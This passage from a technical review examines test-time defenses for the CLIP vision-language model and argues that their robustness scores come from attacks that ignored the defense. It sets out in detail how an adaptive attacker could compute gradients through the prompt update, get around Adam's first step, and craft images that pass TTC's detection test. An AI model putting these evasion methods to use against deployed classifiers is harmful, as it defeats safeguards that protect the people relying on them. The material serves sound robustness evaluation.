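A softmax turns these scores into weights, and the final prediction is the weighted average of the views' predictions. The method assumes that an attacked original lies far from its own crops in embedding space, and Sheng and colleagues report that its weight falls close to zero. The printed formula must omit a scaling factor, because without one a view with a reliability of 0.9 would get only 1.35 times the weight of a view at 0.6.

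### The headline scores and the attacks behind them

The table gives the main averages in percent, with TAPT's independent visual and text prompts.

| Method | Image encoder | Budget | Attack | Datasets | Undefended CLIP | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAPT | ViT-B/16 | 1/255 | AutoAttack | 11 | 0.1 | 53.8 |
| TAPT | ViT-B/32 | 1/255 | AutoAttack | 11 | 0.1 | 49.0 |
| R-TPT | ResNet50 | 1/255 | PGD, 7 steps | 8 | 2.4 | 45.8 |
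| R-TPT | ViT-B/16 | 4/255 | PGD, 100 steps | 8 | 3.0 | 41.2 |
| R-TPT | ViT-L/14 | 4/255 | PGD, 100 steps | 8 | 3.8 | 51.4 |

Neither method loses much clean accuracy. R-TPT averages 61.1% on clean images with ViT-B/16, compared with 61.4% for undefended CLIP. TAPT is 10.4 points more accurate on clean images than the fixed prompts it starts from.

Sheng and colleagues state that they attack CLIP before adaptation. In their evaluation of TAPT, Wang and colleagues describe a white-box attacker with full knowledge of the target model's architecture and parameters. But this attacker alters the images "prior to inference", and the attack's formula contains CLIP's two encoders and no adaptation step. The instructions for Wang and colleagues' code confirm that the attack comes before adaptation. Users generate a folder of adversarial images with a separate program, the one for training fixed prompts,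 and TAPT then reads images from that folder. The choice of program suggests that the attack targeted CLIP with the fixed prompts, although the instructions don't specify this. In either case, the attacker's gradients never passed through the prompt update, so "white-box" applies only to the model before it adapts. Wang and colleagues also tried two attacks meant to account for the defense, which the next section examines.

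### Stronger attacks that do less damage

If these scores measured worst-case robustness, a stronger attack would lower them. But with TAPT on ViT-B/16, accuracy on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, is 79.0% under PGD and 80.3% under the stronger AutoAttack. One point on one dataset could be noise, but the averages also rise, and by more. *TAME* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group that mixes several prompts for each image, lists results for four attacks at ε = 1/255. CW is the Carlini–Wagner attack, and the fixed prompts are TAPT's starting point.

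| Image encoder | Defense | DI | PGD | AutoAttack | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Fixed prompts | 27.5 | 22.7 | 17.2 | 8.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | TAPT | 50.1 | 48.1 | 53.8 | 54.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | R-TPT | 45.1 | 48.9 | 51.4 | 51.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | Fixed prompts | 26.4 | 20.8 | 11.0 | 8.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | TAPT | 47.6 | 46.6 | 49.0 | 49.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | R-TPT | 45.3 | 44.2 | 46.3 | 46.0 |

The accuracy of the fixed prompts falls steadily from left to right. Both test-time defenses keep the highest accuracy under AutoAttack and CW, the two attacks that most damage the fixed prompts. TAPT on ViT-B/16 is 5.7 points more accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD, and its accuracy is higher on at least ten of the eleven datasets. On food pictures, it rises from 65.7% to 76.2%.

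One would expect this pattern if all four attacks ran against a static model. PGD keeps raising the loss for 100 steps, so it can push an image deep into the wrong class. CW, at its usual settings, seeks the smallest change that crosses the boundary, and AutoAttack stops once it has fooled the model. Images from CW and AutoAttack therefore lie closer to the boundary, where a small change of prompt or a slight crop can return them to the correct class. The ranking in the TAPT rows probably reflects how far each attack pushed images past the boundary rather than how well it searched. AutoAttack can also return images unchanged, which misled several evaluations in the 2022 study and may have added to TAPT's score. This can explain less of the rise for R-TPT if the attack targeted plain CLIP, because AutoAttack fooled plain CLIP on nearly every image.

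The attacks in Sheng and colleagues' own paper also rank differently against R-TPT than against undefended CLIP. On flowers, one-step FGSM is the weakest of their four attacks against undefended CLIP, which keeps 4.8% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. Against R-TPT, FGSM is the strongest of the four, leaving 49.2% accuracy, compared with 51.9% under PGD and 54.7% under DeepFool, another attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error. Textures show the same reversal, with R-TPT keeping 32.5% under FGSM and 33.5% under PGD. Sheng and colleagues apparently used the ResNet50 encoder throughout. Athalye and colleagues listed a one-step attack beating a many-step one among their symptoms, but the likely cause here is the transfer, as it probably was for the vision transformers attacked without their prompts.

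*SS-TPT* (2026), a separate group's paper proposing a rival method, reports a similar result for R-TPT on Caltech101, with 73.6% accuracy under AutoAttack but 66.5% under DI.

### A dataset the attack seems to have missed

The column for Aircraft, a dataset of airplane models, cannot be right in Sheng and colleagues' tables, because every method has the same accuracy on attacked images as on clean ones. Undefended CLIP with ViT-B/16 scores 23.9% on both, although PGD reduced its accuracy to 0.0% on each of the other seven datasets. The same fault appears for all the encoders and for the trained defenses they compare with R-TPT. The simplest explanation is that the evaluation used clean images instead of attacked ones.

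Nothing about airplanes makes CLIP immune. In *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026), undefended CLIP with ViT-L/14 scores 0.0% on attacked Aircraft images, where Sheng and colleagues list 30.0%. The averages need recomputing without that dataset:

| Encoder and budget | Method | Average as reported | Average without Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, 1/255 | Undefended CLIP | 2.4% | 0.5% |
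| ResNet50, 1/255 | Plain vote over views | 41.3% | 44.8% |
| ResNet50, 1/255 | R-TPT | 45.8% | 49.9% |
| ViT-B/16, 4/255 | Undefended CLIP | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B/16, 4/255 | Plain vote over views | 33.7% | 35.2% |
| ViT-B/16, 4/255 | R-TPT | 41.2% | 43.7% |
| ViT-L/14, 4/255 | Undefended CLIP | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| ViT-L/14, 4/255 | Plain vote over views | 44.8% | 46.7% |
| ViT-L/14, 4/255 | R-TPT | 51.4% | 54.3% |

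Dropping the Aircraft column raises R-TPT's averages, because Aircraft is so hard that even R-TPT's clean accuracy on it pulled them down. So the error did not create R-TPT's lead. Correcting the column instead lowers the averages a little. *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (2026) gives the same results as Sheng and colleagues for the other seven datasets with ViT-B/16, but gives 13.2% for R-TPT on Aircraft instead of 23.9%, which makes the average 39.9%. With ViT-L/14, *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* gives 17.2% instead of 31.7%, which makes the average 49.6%.

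The same paper reports an odd result for its own defense, MAC, which scores 28.0% on clean Aircraft images and 31.3% on attacked ones. True robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can choose to leave the image unchanged.

### Does the prompt do the work?

Sheng and colleagues measured the parts of R-TPT separately, with the ResNet50 encoder at ε = 1/255. These are their averages over the eight datasets, with Aircraft included:

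| Parts in use | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (undefended CLIP) | 53.2% | 2.4% |
| Entropy minimization | 55.2% | 3.6% |
| Plain vote | 50.6% | 41.3% |
| Plain vote, entropy minimization | 53.3% | 44.3% |
| Weighted vote | 51.6% | 44.3% |
| Weighted vote, entropy minimization (R-TPT) | 53.7% | 45.8% |

Tuning the prompt raises robust accuracy by 1.2 points on its own and by 1.5 points when added to the weighted vote. Averaging the predictions over the views, without tuning, provides about 90% of R-TPT's gain over undefended CLIP. On the other two encoders, excluding Aircraft, it provides 80% of the gain for ViT-B/16 and 86% for ViT-L/14. Tuning the prompt helps clean accuracy more than robust accuracy. Voting lowers clean accuracy by roughly two points, and tuning recovers them.

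This result is expected because changing a text prompt cannot move the image embedding, and Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that tuning the prompt rarely corrects an adversarial image. The views are different images, however, so their embeddings differ. PGD optimizes its pixel changes for one exact position of the picture, and a slight shift or rescaling disrupts them.

MAC's results indicate roughly how much the position matters. MAC also averages predictions over altered views, after adding its own changes to counter the attack. Removing small rotations, shifts and rescalings reduced its average robust accuracy from 45.2% to 6.0%, whereas removing blur, noise or color changes lowered it by at most 2.9 points. MAC also uses these alterations to estimate how badly an image has been damaged, so part of the drop may come from disrupting that estimate.

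The results for R-TPT also don't test its central argument, which is that test-time prompt tuning should minimize entropy without the KL term. The row for entropy minimization alone has exactly the same clean and robust figures as the row elsewhere in the paper for TPT, the original method, which minimizes marginal entropy with the KL term included. Dropping the term is a reasonable idea, but Sheng and colleagues don't show what it adds, because no row compares entropy with and without it under the same vote.

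For TAPT, the prompt update seems to matter much more. In their supplement, Wang and colleagues report these robust accuracies on ImageNet, which match their results for ViT-B/32 under PGD:

| Loss used for the update | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| No update (fixed prompts) | 21.2% |
| Alignment with stored statistics | 28.7% |
| Marginal entropy | 38.3% |
| Both | 48.2% |

Marginal entropy adds 17 points in Wang and colleagues' tests of TAPT but barely one to CLIP in Sheng and colleagues' tests. This is probably because TAPT also tunes visual prompts in nine layers of the image encoder, so the update can move the image embedding. The losses may produce the gain by guiding the prompts toward ones with which CLIP recognizes the image correctly, or any change to the visual prompts may spoil an attack computed for the old ones. Testing a random change of the same size would have helped distinguish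 these explanations, but Wang and colleagues don't report such a test.

Entropy alone is a poor guide to the right class, since a model can lower it by giving every image the same confident answer. This may happen when TAPT never resets its prompt. Robust accuracy then drops from 49.9% to 0.5% on ImageNet and from 47.9% to 3.8% on the other datasets. Resetting every 32 images rather than after each one raised the ImageNet score to 51.6% but lowered the score on the other datasets to 44.5%. Wang and colleagues recommend resetting after every image, partly because an attacker could otherwise use one image to corrupt the prompt for the next.

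### Would an attacker know about the defense?

Sheng and colleagues defend their protocol by arguing that real attackers know the public models but not the victim's algorithm. Few users can afford to train a model like CLIP, so most use one of a handful of public versions, which an attacker can also download.

Someone who posts adversarial pictures online, hoping to fool whatever system processes them, would probably attack public CLIP without adapting the attack to a defense. R-TPT is useful against that person. With ViT-B/16, it raises accuracy under attack from zero to about 40% at a perturbation budget of 4/255, with no labeled data and little loss on clean images. Much of the benefit also remains with less computation. On a dataset of human actions, cutting the number of views from 64 to 16 reduced the time per image from 0.58 to 0.20 seconds and robust accuracy only from 41.0% to 40.0%.

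The assumption is fragile for a published defense, though. Sheng and colleagues have released R-TPT's code, and the more people adopt the method, the easier it is to guess that a given system uses it. Since the vote provides most of the robustness, an attacker would only need to suspect that the system averages over altered copies of an image, which is also a common way to improve accuracy on ordinary images.

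Even an attacker unaware of the defense may do more damage than the reported tests show. DI, a general-purpose method for making attacks transfer to unknown models, is PGD with random resizing and padding at each step. In tests for *TAME*, Wang and colleagues found that DI lowered R-TPT's accuracy on ViT-B/16 to 45.1%, compared with 48.9% under PGD. On ViT-B/32, DI was about a point less effective than PGD. Plain PGD on a single view is therefore not reliably the strongest attack that can be made without knowing the defense.

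R-TPT is also not clearly the best choice under its own assumption. Sheng and colleagues compared it with CLIP encoders that other researchers had retrained for robustness, using ViT-B/32 at ε = 4/255. Excluding the Aircraft dataset, the attack lowers R-TPT's average accuracy from 62.5% to 39.1%. It lowers the average for FARE, the retrained encoder of Schlarmann and colleagues, from 46.9% to 44.7%. R-TPT is therefore far more accurate on clean images but less accurate on attacked ones.

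That two-point loss is suspiciously small for an attack with a budget of 4/255, and the results for TeCoA, another of the retrained encoders, suggest why. Sheng and colleagues report TeCoA twice, with the same image encoder, budget and clean accuracy (37.3% without Aircraft). Its robust accuracy is 35.9% in the comparison with R-TPT, but 14.0% in a table where TeCoA is the base model for test-time defenses. They don't comment on the difference, but the natural explanation is that the attacked images came from ordinary CLIP in the first case and from TeCoA itself in the second. If so, the transfer protocol overstated TeCoA's white-box robustness by 22 points, even though TeCoA has no test-time defense to confuse the attacker.

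R-TPT's 39.1% in that comparison and the headline averages for both R-TPT and TAPT are scores of the first kind. The corresponding figure for undefended CLIP, near zero, comes from an attack on the model being tested. A gain of 40 or 50 points over undefended CLIP therefore combines any robustness the defense adds with the advantage of facing an attack that did not target the adapted model. R-TPT's and TAPT's predictions depend on random views and a prompt tuned at test time, so the size of this advantage can't be inferred from TeCoA's and has to be measured by attacking the adapted model.

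## How can an attack account for a prompt that changes with the image?

An attacker can treat the prompt update as part of the classifier and look for an image that the model still gets wrong after the update. The attacker's gradient then has two terms, one for the pixels' direct effect on the prediction and one for their effect through the prompt. No published attack appears to have used both terms against test-time prompt tuning of CLIP. Wang and colleagues tested TAPT with two attacks that they call adaptive, but neither, as described, includes the pixels' effect on the prompt. One of the two has exactly the same scores as the ordinary DI attack.

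### The gradient through a prompt update

TAPT and R-TPT both draw random views of an image, keep the most confident ones, take one step on the prompt, and predict with the new prompt. If the step is plain gradient descent, the new prompt is

$$P'(x)=P-\eta\,\nabla_P L(x,P)$$

Here P is the starting prompt, L is the defender's loss on the kept views, and η is the defender's learning rate. P is the same for every image, but P′ depends on the image x. Let A(x, P′) be the attacker's loss, such as the cross-entropy of the final prediction. Changing a pixel changes A directly and also through P′, so by the chain rule

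$$\frac{dA}{dx}=\underbrace{\nabla_x A(x,P')}_{\text{direct term}}-\underbrace{\eta\,\big[\nabla_x\nabla_P L(x,P)\big]\,\nabla_{P'}A(x,P')}_{\text{update term}}$$

The expression in square brackets is a mixed second derivative. The defender follows the gradient of L with respect to the prompt, and the mixed derivative measures how that gradient changes with each pixel. The attacker multiplies it by ∇_{P′}A, which gives the prompt changes that would hurt the prediction, to find pixels that make the defender's own update harmful.

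The attacks behind the headline scores of TAPT and R-TPT used neither term, because they targeted a static model.

An example with one pixel and a one-number prompt P shows what this can miss. Let x, between −1 and 1, be the pixel change as a fraction of the budget, and let P start at 0. The model computes a feature x + P, whose normal value is 0, and the defender minimizes L = ½(x + P)², a smooth version of TAPT's alignment loss. Suppose the correct class, "dog", leads "cat" by 0.2 − 2x − 5P, and η is 0.5.

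An attacker who ignores the update raises x to 1. This gives a lead of −1.8, so the static model predicts "cat". But the defender's gradient is now 1, so the prompt moves to −0.5. The lead becomes 0.2 − 2 + 2.5 = 0.7, and the prediction returns to "dog".

An attacker who includes the prompt update should lower x instead of raising it. Each unit of x directly changes the lead by −2. It also moves the prompt by −0.5, and each unit of the prompt changes the lead by −5, which contributes +2.5. The total is +0.5 per unit of x, so lowering x reduces the lead.

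| Attack follows | x | Lead before the update | New prompt | Lead after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct term only | 1 | −1.8 (cat) | −0.5 | 0.7 (dog) |
| Both terms | −1 | 2.2 (dog) | 0.5 | −0.3 (cat) |

An attack on the static model would move away from the image that defeats the defense, because the static model classifies that image more confidently than the original.

With these numbers, the prompt's response outweighs the direct effect. If each unit of the prompt changed the lead by −3 instead of −5, the total would be −0.5, and the direct term alone would have the right sign. In an image with thousands of pixels, the update term may reverse the sign for some pixels and not for others.

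### Random views, view selection and memory

The same image gives a different P′ each time the defender draws new views. The attacker can handle this with expectation over transformation (EoT), which averages the gradient over several complete runs of the defense. Gradients pass easily through TAPT's crops and flips. R-TPT uses AugMix, which also includes operations such as reducing the number of brightness levels. The gradient of these operations is zero almost everywhere, so the attacker needs to approximate it, using backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

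Averaging is slow but feasible. Wang and colleagues found that TAPT with independent prompts adds about 0.165 seconds of computation per image. With 100 attack steps and 20 draws per step, running the defense would take about five and a half minutes per image, or nearly four days for 1,000 images on one GPU. The attacker's gradient computations would add to this time, and processing images in batches would reduce it.

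View selection is another obstacle because each view is either kept or discarded. TAPT keeps the 10% of views with the lowest entropy, and a tiny pixel change usually leaves that selection unchanged, so the gradient contains no information about how to alter it. The simplest remedy is to hold the selection fixed while computing the gradient and select again at the next attack step.

The attacker can also soften the selection in the gradient computation by giving each view a weight

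$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left((H_i-H_{cut})/T\right)}$$

where H_i is the view's entropy, H_cut is the cutoff and T sets how gradual the transition is. With a cutoff of 0.41 and T = 0.05, views with entropies of 0.40 and 0.42 get weights of 0.55 and 0.45 instead of 1 and 0. The gradient then shows how to make a misleading view confident enough for the defender to keep. A fixed selection can't show this.

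Attacking TAPT takes much less memory than storing every intermediate result for all 64 views, which computing gradients would normally require. Once the selection of views is fixed, only about six of them influence the prompt, and TAPT uses that prompt to classify only the original image. TAME, the follow-up to TAPT, draws 256 views but also keeps only a tenth of them.

The attacker can reduce memory use further by backpropagating through one view at a time. The entropy of the average prediction depends on all the kept views, so the attacker first runs them without storing intermediate results and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each view's output. The attacker then runs each view again separately to compute its contribution to the full gradient.

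The mixed second derivative would be enormous if the attacker wrote it out in full. TAPT tunes about 23,000 numbers, and a standard CLIP input has about 150,000 pixel values, so the matrix would have roughly 3.5 billion entries. But the attacker needs only its product with one vector, v = ∇_{P′}A, and two ordinary gradients are enough to approximate that:

$$\big[\nabla_x\nabla_P L(x,P)\big]v\approx\frac{\nabla_x L(x,P+hv)-\nabla_x L(x,P-hv)}{2h}$$

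The attacker shifts the prompt by a small amount h along v in both directions, using the same views each time, and compares the resulting pixel gradients.

R-TPT needs more computation because all 64 views contribute to its prediction. An attacker could design the image against a 16-view version, which is nearly as robust in the published tests, and then try it on the full defense. Croce and colleagues similarly attacked a version of Hedge Defense with 5 optimization steps instead of 20, and the resulting images succeeded against the full defense more often than images transferred from the static model.

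### Why exact gradients miss most of Adam's first step

TAPT and R-TPT take one step with the optimizer Adam (TAPT uses a variant, AdamW) instead of plain gradient descent. Using Adam nearly removes the update term from the exact gradient.

Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. At the first step, each average contains only one gradient. After Adam's standard correction for short averages, each number in the prompt moves by

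$$P'_j-P_j=-\eta\,\frac{g_j}{|g_j|+\kappa}$$

where g_j is the gradient for that number and κ is a tiny constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. (AdamW also shrinks the prompt slightly, by an amount that doesn't depend on the image.) Unless g_j is extremely small, the fraction is almost exactly 1 or −1, so Adam moves the number by η in the direction opposite to the gradient's sign. At TAPT's learning rate, gradients of 0.001 and 0.02 both produce a step of 0.0005.

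Doubling a gradient from 0.001 to 0.002 would double a plain gradient step, but it changes Adam's first step by only about 0.0005%. Unrolling the defense, which means differentiating through every operation in it, therefore gives an attacker little beyond the direct term. The exceptions are prompt numbers whose gradients are close to 10⁻⁸. For these, the derivative of the step can reach η/κ, or 50,000 for TAPT, so a few numbers whose gradients are about to change sign may outweigh the rest of the update term.

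The image can affect the prompt considerably even when the derivative is nearly zero, because it determines the direction in which every number in the prompt moves. As the attacker changes the pixels, P′ stays almost constant until one of the gradients changes sign, and then the corresponding number jumps by 2η.

In the one-pixel example, a sign step moves the prompt to −0.5 for any positive x and to 0.5 for any negative x. The lead is then 2.7 − 2x for positive x and −2.3 − 2x for negative x, so within the budget every positive x produces "dog" and every negative x produces "cat". The derivative is −2 on both sides, so an attacker who starts at 0.1 and follows the exact gradient raises x to 1 and fails, even though a small decrease to below zero would have succeeded. This is gradient obfuscation in the strict sense, because adversarial images exist and the gradient points away from them.

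More random starting points would help in this example, since half of them are on the negative side. But with 23,000 prompt numbers, an attacker can't count on starting in the right place.

The problem is less severe when the defense takes several steps, because Adam's second step depends on how the second gradient compares with the first. If the second gradient is half as large, that step is about 7% shorter than if the two were equal, so exact gradients carry more information about the update. Defenders also have a reason to take more steps, since Wang and colleagues found that going from one step to four raised TAME's average robust accuracy from 18.3% to 28.8% at ε = 4/255, but only from 51.6% to 53.1% at 1/255.

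### Freeze the new prompt or replace Adam?

One practical attack treats P′ as a constant at each step. The attacker runs the real defense on the current image, changes the image along the direct term of the gradient while holding the resulting prompt fixed, then runs the defense again on the changed image. With a fixed set of views and one Adam step, the direct term is almost the exact gradient, except close to a jump. Croce and colleagues used the same approach against closed-loop control.

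The other option is to replace Adam with plain gradient descent in the backward pass only. The attacker still runs the real defense to get P′, but computes the update term as if a plain gradient step had produced P′. This is BPDA with a stand-in that, unlike a constant prompt, responds to the image. In the one-pixel example, the total becomes +0.5 again, so the attacker who starts at 0.1 lowers x, crosses zero and succeeds.

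The plain gradient step that stands in for Adam's needs its own step size. With TAPT's learning rate and a gradient of 0.001, it would move the prompt only a thousandth as far as Adam does, making the update term far too small. A reasonable choice is to scale the plain step so that it moves the prompt as far overall as the Adam step did. The attacker can try several scales, since none of them gives the true gradient.

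Running both attacks could help show whether TAPT's new prompt helps CLIP recognize the image or only makes pixel changes computed for the old prompt less effective. An attack that treats P′ as constant computes its changes for the new prompt, so it should remove any robustness that comes only from the mismatch between the old changes and the new prompt. If TAPT withstood that attack but failed when the attacker added the update term, its robustness would depend on how the prompt changes with the pixels.

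For R-TPT, the attacker may not need the update term, because Sheng and colleagues found that most of the robustness comes from voting over the views. An attack on the vote can use ordinary first derivatives, averaged over random draws. This attack would take little computation, so it would be a good one to try first. If the defense scored low against it, the more elaborate attack would be unnecessary.

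The closest precedent for following the update itself is the attack on ATLD+, one of the nine defenses in the 2022 study. ATLD+ changes the image in a single optimization step. Croce and colleagues modified its code to let gradients flow through that step and measured 12.6% robust accuracy instead of the reported 65.07%. We can't tell how much of the drop came from following the update, because the original score came from transfer attacks and Croce and colleagues also increased the number of random restarts to 100. They don't report the same attack without those gradients.

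### The two adaptive attacks on TAPT

In an attack that Wang and colleagues call "defense-aware", the attacker knows that TAPT will change the prompt and responds by adding input diversity, as DI does. TAPT's average accuracy under this attack is 50.1% at ε = 1/255.

The same group's paper on TAME lists TAPT's scores under ordinary DI, and these match the "defense-aware" scores to one decimal place on all eleven datasets. The "defense-aware" attack therefore seems to be the DI run from the main results under another name. It is also weaker than plain PGD, which leaves 48.1% accuracy.

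DI applies a new random transformation at each step, which roughly averages over the transformations across many steps. But it uses resizing and padding rather than TAPT's crops and flips, and the prompt stays fixed during the attack. DI makes sense for an attacker who can't access the defended model and must rely on the attack transferring. An attacker with full access can run TAPT and attack the result.

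Their other attack, which they call white-box, optimizes against CLIP's classification loss and TAPT's alignment loss together. It leaves 46.3%. Wang and colleagues give no formula, but the natural reading is that the attacker tries to cause an error while keeping the image's internal features close to the stored values:

$$\max_{x'}\;A(x',P)-\lambda L_{align}(x',P)$$

where λ sets the weight of the alignment loss. If so, the attack computes both losses with the starting prompt. Its gradient contains ∇_x L_align, which shows how the pixels change the size of the alignment loss. To follow the prompt update, it would need the mixed second derivative, which shows how the pixels change the direction in which the defender moves the prompt.

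In the one-pixel example, this attack with the starting prompt maximizes 2x − λx²/2, apart from a constant. The best x is the smaller of 2/λ and 1, which is positive for every λ, but only negative values defeat the defense. With λ = 4, the attacker chooses x = 0.5, which reduces the damage to the static model and still leaves "dog" ahead by 0.45 after a plain gradient update.

The attack on TAPT also omits the entropy loss, so the attacker was trying to satisfy only the alignment loss. In the ImageNet tests, entropy alone added more than twice as much robustness as alignment alone. Alignment may matter more for TAME, where Wang and colleagues found that it raised accuracy from 25.3% to 57.6% on its own, while entropy alone raised it only to 30.5%.

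The description of the white-box attack also doesn't mention averaging over TAPT's random views. An attack that never runs the defense doesn't need this averaging, but the images it produces are still transfer attacks from a static model.

### Does accounting for the defense weaken an attack?

Wang and colleagues argue that TAPT creates a "strategic dilemma" for attackers, because the defense works well against attacks that ignore it, and accounting for it makes an attack less effective. The argument has some logic, since an image that has to fool CLIP and also keep its features normal must meet two conditions instead of one, and fewer images within the budget may meet both.

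Accounting for the alignment loss made the attack more effective than PGD on all eleven datasets, so their own results don't show the second half of the dilemma. Average accuracy was only 1.8 points lower than under PGD, but on the satellite photographs of EuroSAT it dropped from 36.2% to 29.5%. The joint attack also lowered average accuracy more than AutoAttack and the Carlini–Wagner attack against the same version of TAPT.

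Wang and colleagues mention that the attack converges much more slowly, which is a reason to run it for longer. They report neither the number of steps nor how accuracy changed as the attack continued. If accuracy was still falling when they stopped, 46.3% is a loose upper bound on accuracy even under this incomplete attack.

An attacker with full access can also run several attacks on each image and keep whichever one works. Adding a weak adaptive attack to PGD therefore never lowers the success rate below that of PGD alone, though it takes more computation.

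The apparent dilemma probably comes from asking the attacker to avoid the defense rather than defeat it. *ATAC* (2025) reports both kinds of attack on another CLIP defense, which uses random views to correct the image embedding and leaves the prompt unchanged. One attack, much like the joint attack on TAPT, tried to raise the original CLIP model's loss while keeping the correction from activating. Average accuracy over six datasets was 24.3% under that attack, but only 7.2% under an attack that raised the loss of the complete defense, averaged over its random views.

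TAPT would not necessarily fall as far, since its prompt update is a different mechanism. Its robustness could still exceed the 17.2% that its fixed starting prompts keep under AutoAttack. Measuring any such extra robustness would require at least an attack that reruns the update at every step and averages over the views.

Such a test seems to be missing from the literature. *ATAC* includes R-TPT as a baseline but attacks it only with ordinary PGD. *You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* breaks six recent test-time defenses for CLIP, but its attack avoids full gradient calculations.

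## What happened when CLIP's test-time defenses met adaptive attacks?

CLIP's test-time defenses have mostly failed against attackers who took them into account. *You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* (ICML 2026) finds that the reported robustness of six recent defenses was substantially overestimated. In *ATAC*, attacks lowered the average robust accuracy of two complete defenses, one from 16.5% to 1.1% and the other from 79.7% to 7.7%. Neither of these two defenses tunes prompts, and there is much less evidence on prompt tuning.

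### The measurement behind the six defenses

A defense that alters every image will make some correct predictions wrong. Many test-time defenses therefore measure something about the image first, such as how far its embedding moves when they add a little noise, and intervene only if the result suggests an attack. According to *You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect*, all six defenses use such a measurement to decide whether to keep or change the static model's prediction. The paper identifies their fundamental weakness as the assumption that this measurement differs between clean and adversarial images.

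The assumption often holds for ordinary attacks. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports how well its own test separates clean images from images attacked with PGD. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random attacked image looks more suspicious than a random clean one, was above 0.95 on all 15 datasets checked. But PGD's loss did not include the test, so the attack was not optimized to avoid suspicious values. The high scores therefore don't show that the test would catch an image designed to pass it.

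CLIP-MAD ("Manipulating Assumed Difference") is an attack that produces such images. It expands the distribution of adversarial images, presumably so that their measurements overlap with those of clean ones. It avoids full gradient calculations and can strengthen existing attacks when combined with them. In experiments on 13 datasets, it markedly reduced the robustness of a range of defenses. The six defenses failed under basic adaptive attacks, which showed that their scores were inflated even without CLIP-MAD. The abstract describes the six only as test-time defenses for CLIP, so the result is not evidence about prompt tuning in particular.

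Other defenses from 2026 keep the measurement and refine it. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) changes only the rule for when an existing defense should intervene. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) combines a measurement of how the embedding drifts under noise with one of how unstable the prediction is. A combined test may catch more of the ordinary attacks, but an attacker who knows about it can add a term for each measurement to the attack's loss.

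### How an image can pass TTC's test

Test-time counterattack (TTC) has a particularly simple test. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, found that weak random noise moves the embedding of an adversarial image less than that of a clean one, which they call "false stability". TTC adds noise n of up to 4/255 per pixel and measures the relative shift

$$m(x)=\frac{\lVert f(x+n)-f(x)\rVert}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}$$

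where f is the image encoder. If the shift is at least 0.2, TTC treats the image as clean and classifies the noisy version. If the shift is smaller, TTC counterattacks by changing the pixels, again by up to 4/255, so as to move the embedding as far as possible from where it was. TTC has no label to aim for. It relies on the idea that the attacker has put the embedding in a bad place, so moving it away will probably help.

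Xing and colleagues explain false stability by arguing that PGD moves the image to a point where the encoder responds strongly in the direction of the attack, while random noise mostly points in other directions. This explanation is incomplete because a strong response in one direction doesn't imply a weak response in the others. The pattern they observed is a property of images made with PGD, and other adversarial images don't necessarily share it.

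With the ViT-B/32 encoder, TTC raised average accuracy on 16 datasets from 2.7% to 39.2% under ten-step PGD at ε = 1/255. Clean accuracy fell from 61.5% to 59.8%. The attacker had CLIP's weights but knew nothing about TTC.

An image that passes the test gets only random noise, which does very little. On its own, noise of the same strength left robust accuracy at 3.9%. The attacker therefore needs an image that CLIP misclassifies and whose embedding shifts enough to look clean:

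$$\max_{x'}\;L\big(f(x'),y\big)+\lambda\,\bar m(x')$$

Here L is the classification loss, y is the correct class, m̄ is the shift averaged over several draws of noise, and λ sets how much the attacker cares about passing the test. Here is how three versions of a dog picture might fare, with invented numbers:

| Image | Lead of "dog" over "cat" | Shift under noise | TTC's response | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
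| Clean | 0.02 | 0.25 | Noise only | Dog |
| Ordinary PGD | −0.10 | 0.12 | Counterattack | Probably dog |
| Attack on both terms | −0.02 | 0.23 | Noise only | Cat |

Ordinary PGD pushes the image much further past the decision boundary than it needs to, into the region that TTC recognizes. The attacker in the last row keeps the image much closer to the boundary so that it passes TTC's test. The noise that TTC adds might move such an image back across the boundary, so a careful attacker would also average the classification loss over the noise.

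An attack on the measurement can take little compute because the measurement uses only the encoder's outputs for the image and its noisy copies. If the image passes the test, TTC never runs the counterattack, so the attacker doesn't have to differentiate through it. The counterattack is itself an optimization, and differentiating through it exactly would require second derivatives.

Raising the threshold so that fewer images pass would lower clean accuracy. At a threshold of 0.4, Xing and colleagues measured 44.5% robust accuracy, but clean accuracy fell to 47.8%. At 0.05, where TTC rarely counterattacks, robust accuracy was 4.6%.

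### TTC under attacks on the whole defense

Xing and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can get around test-time defenses. They formulate one that maximizes CLIP's loss on the counterattacked image and approximates the counterattack with a single step, but they report no results for it.

*ATAC* reports results for two attacks on TTC, both at ε = 4/255. The "avoid" attack uses the objective above, with λ = 1, to keep the counterattack from starting. The "lure" attack lowers the measured shift so that TTC does counterattack, and searches for an image that CLIP still misclassifies afterward. The table gives robust accuracy in percent on six datasets for TTC and ATAC, the defense that the paper proposes.

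| Dataset | TTC, PGD on plain CLIP | TTC, avoid | TTC, lure | ATAC, PGD on plain CLIP | ATAC, avoid | ATAC, lure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 9.1 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 86.3 | 11.3 | 5.8 |
| Caltech256 | 27.3 | 8.8 | 4.6 | 90.9 | 47.5 | 15.8 |
| Pet breeds | 24.6 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 87.5 | 45.8 | 10.8 |
| Cars | 12.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 70.8 | 18.3 | 4.2 |
| EuroSAT | 13.6 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 66.6 | 9.2 | 6.3 |
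| Textures | 11.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 76.1 | 15.4 | 3.3 |
| Average | 16.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 79.7 | 24.6 | 7.7 |

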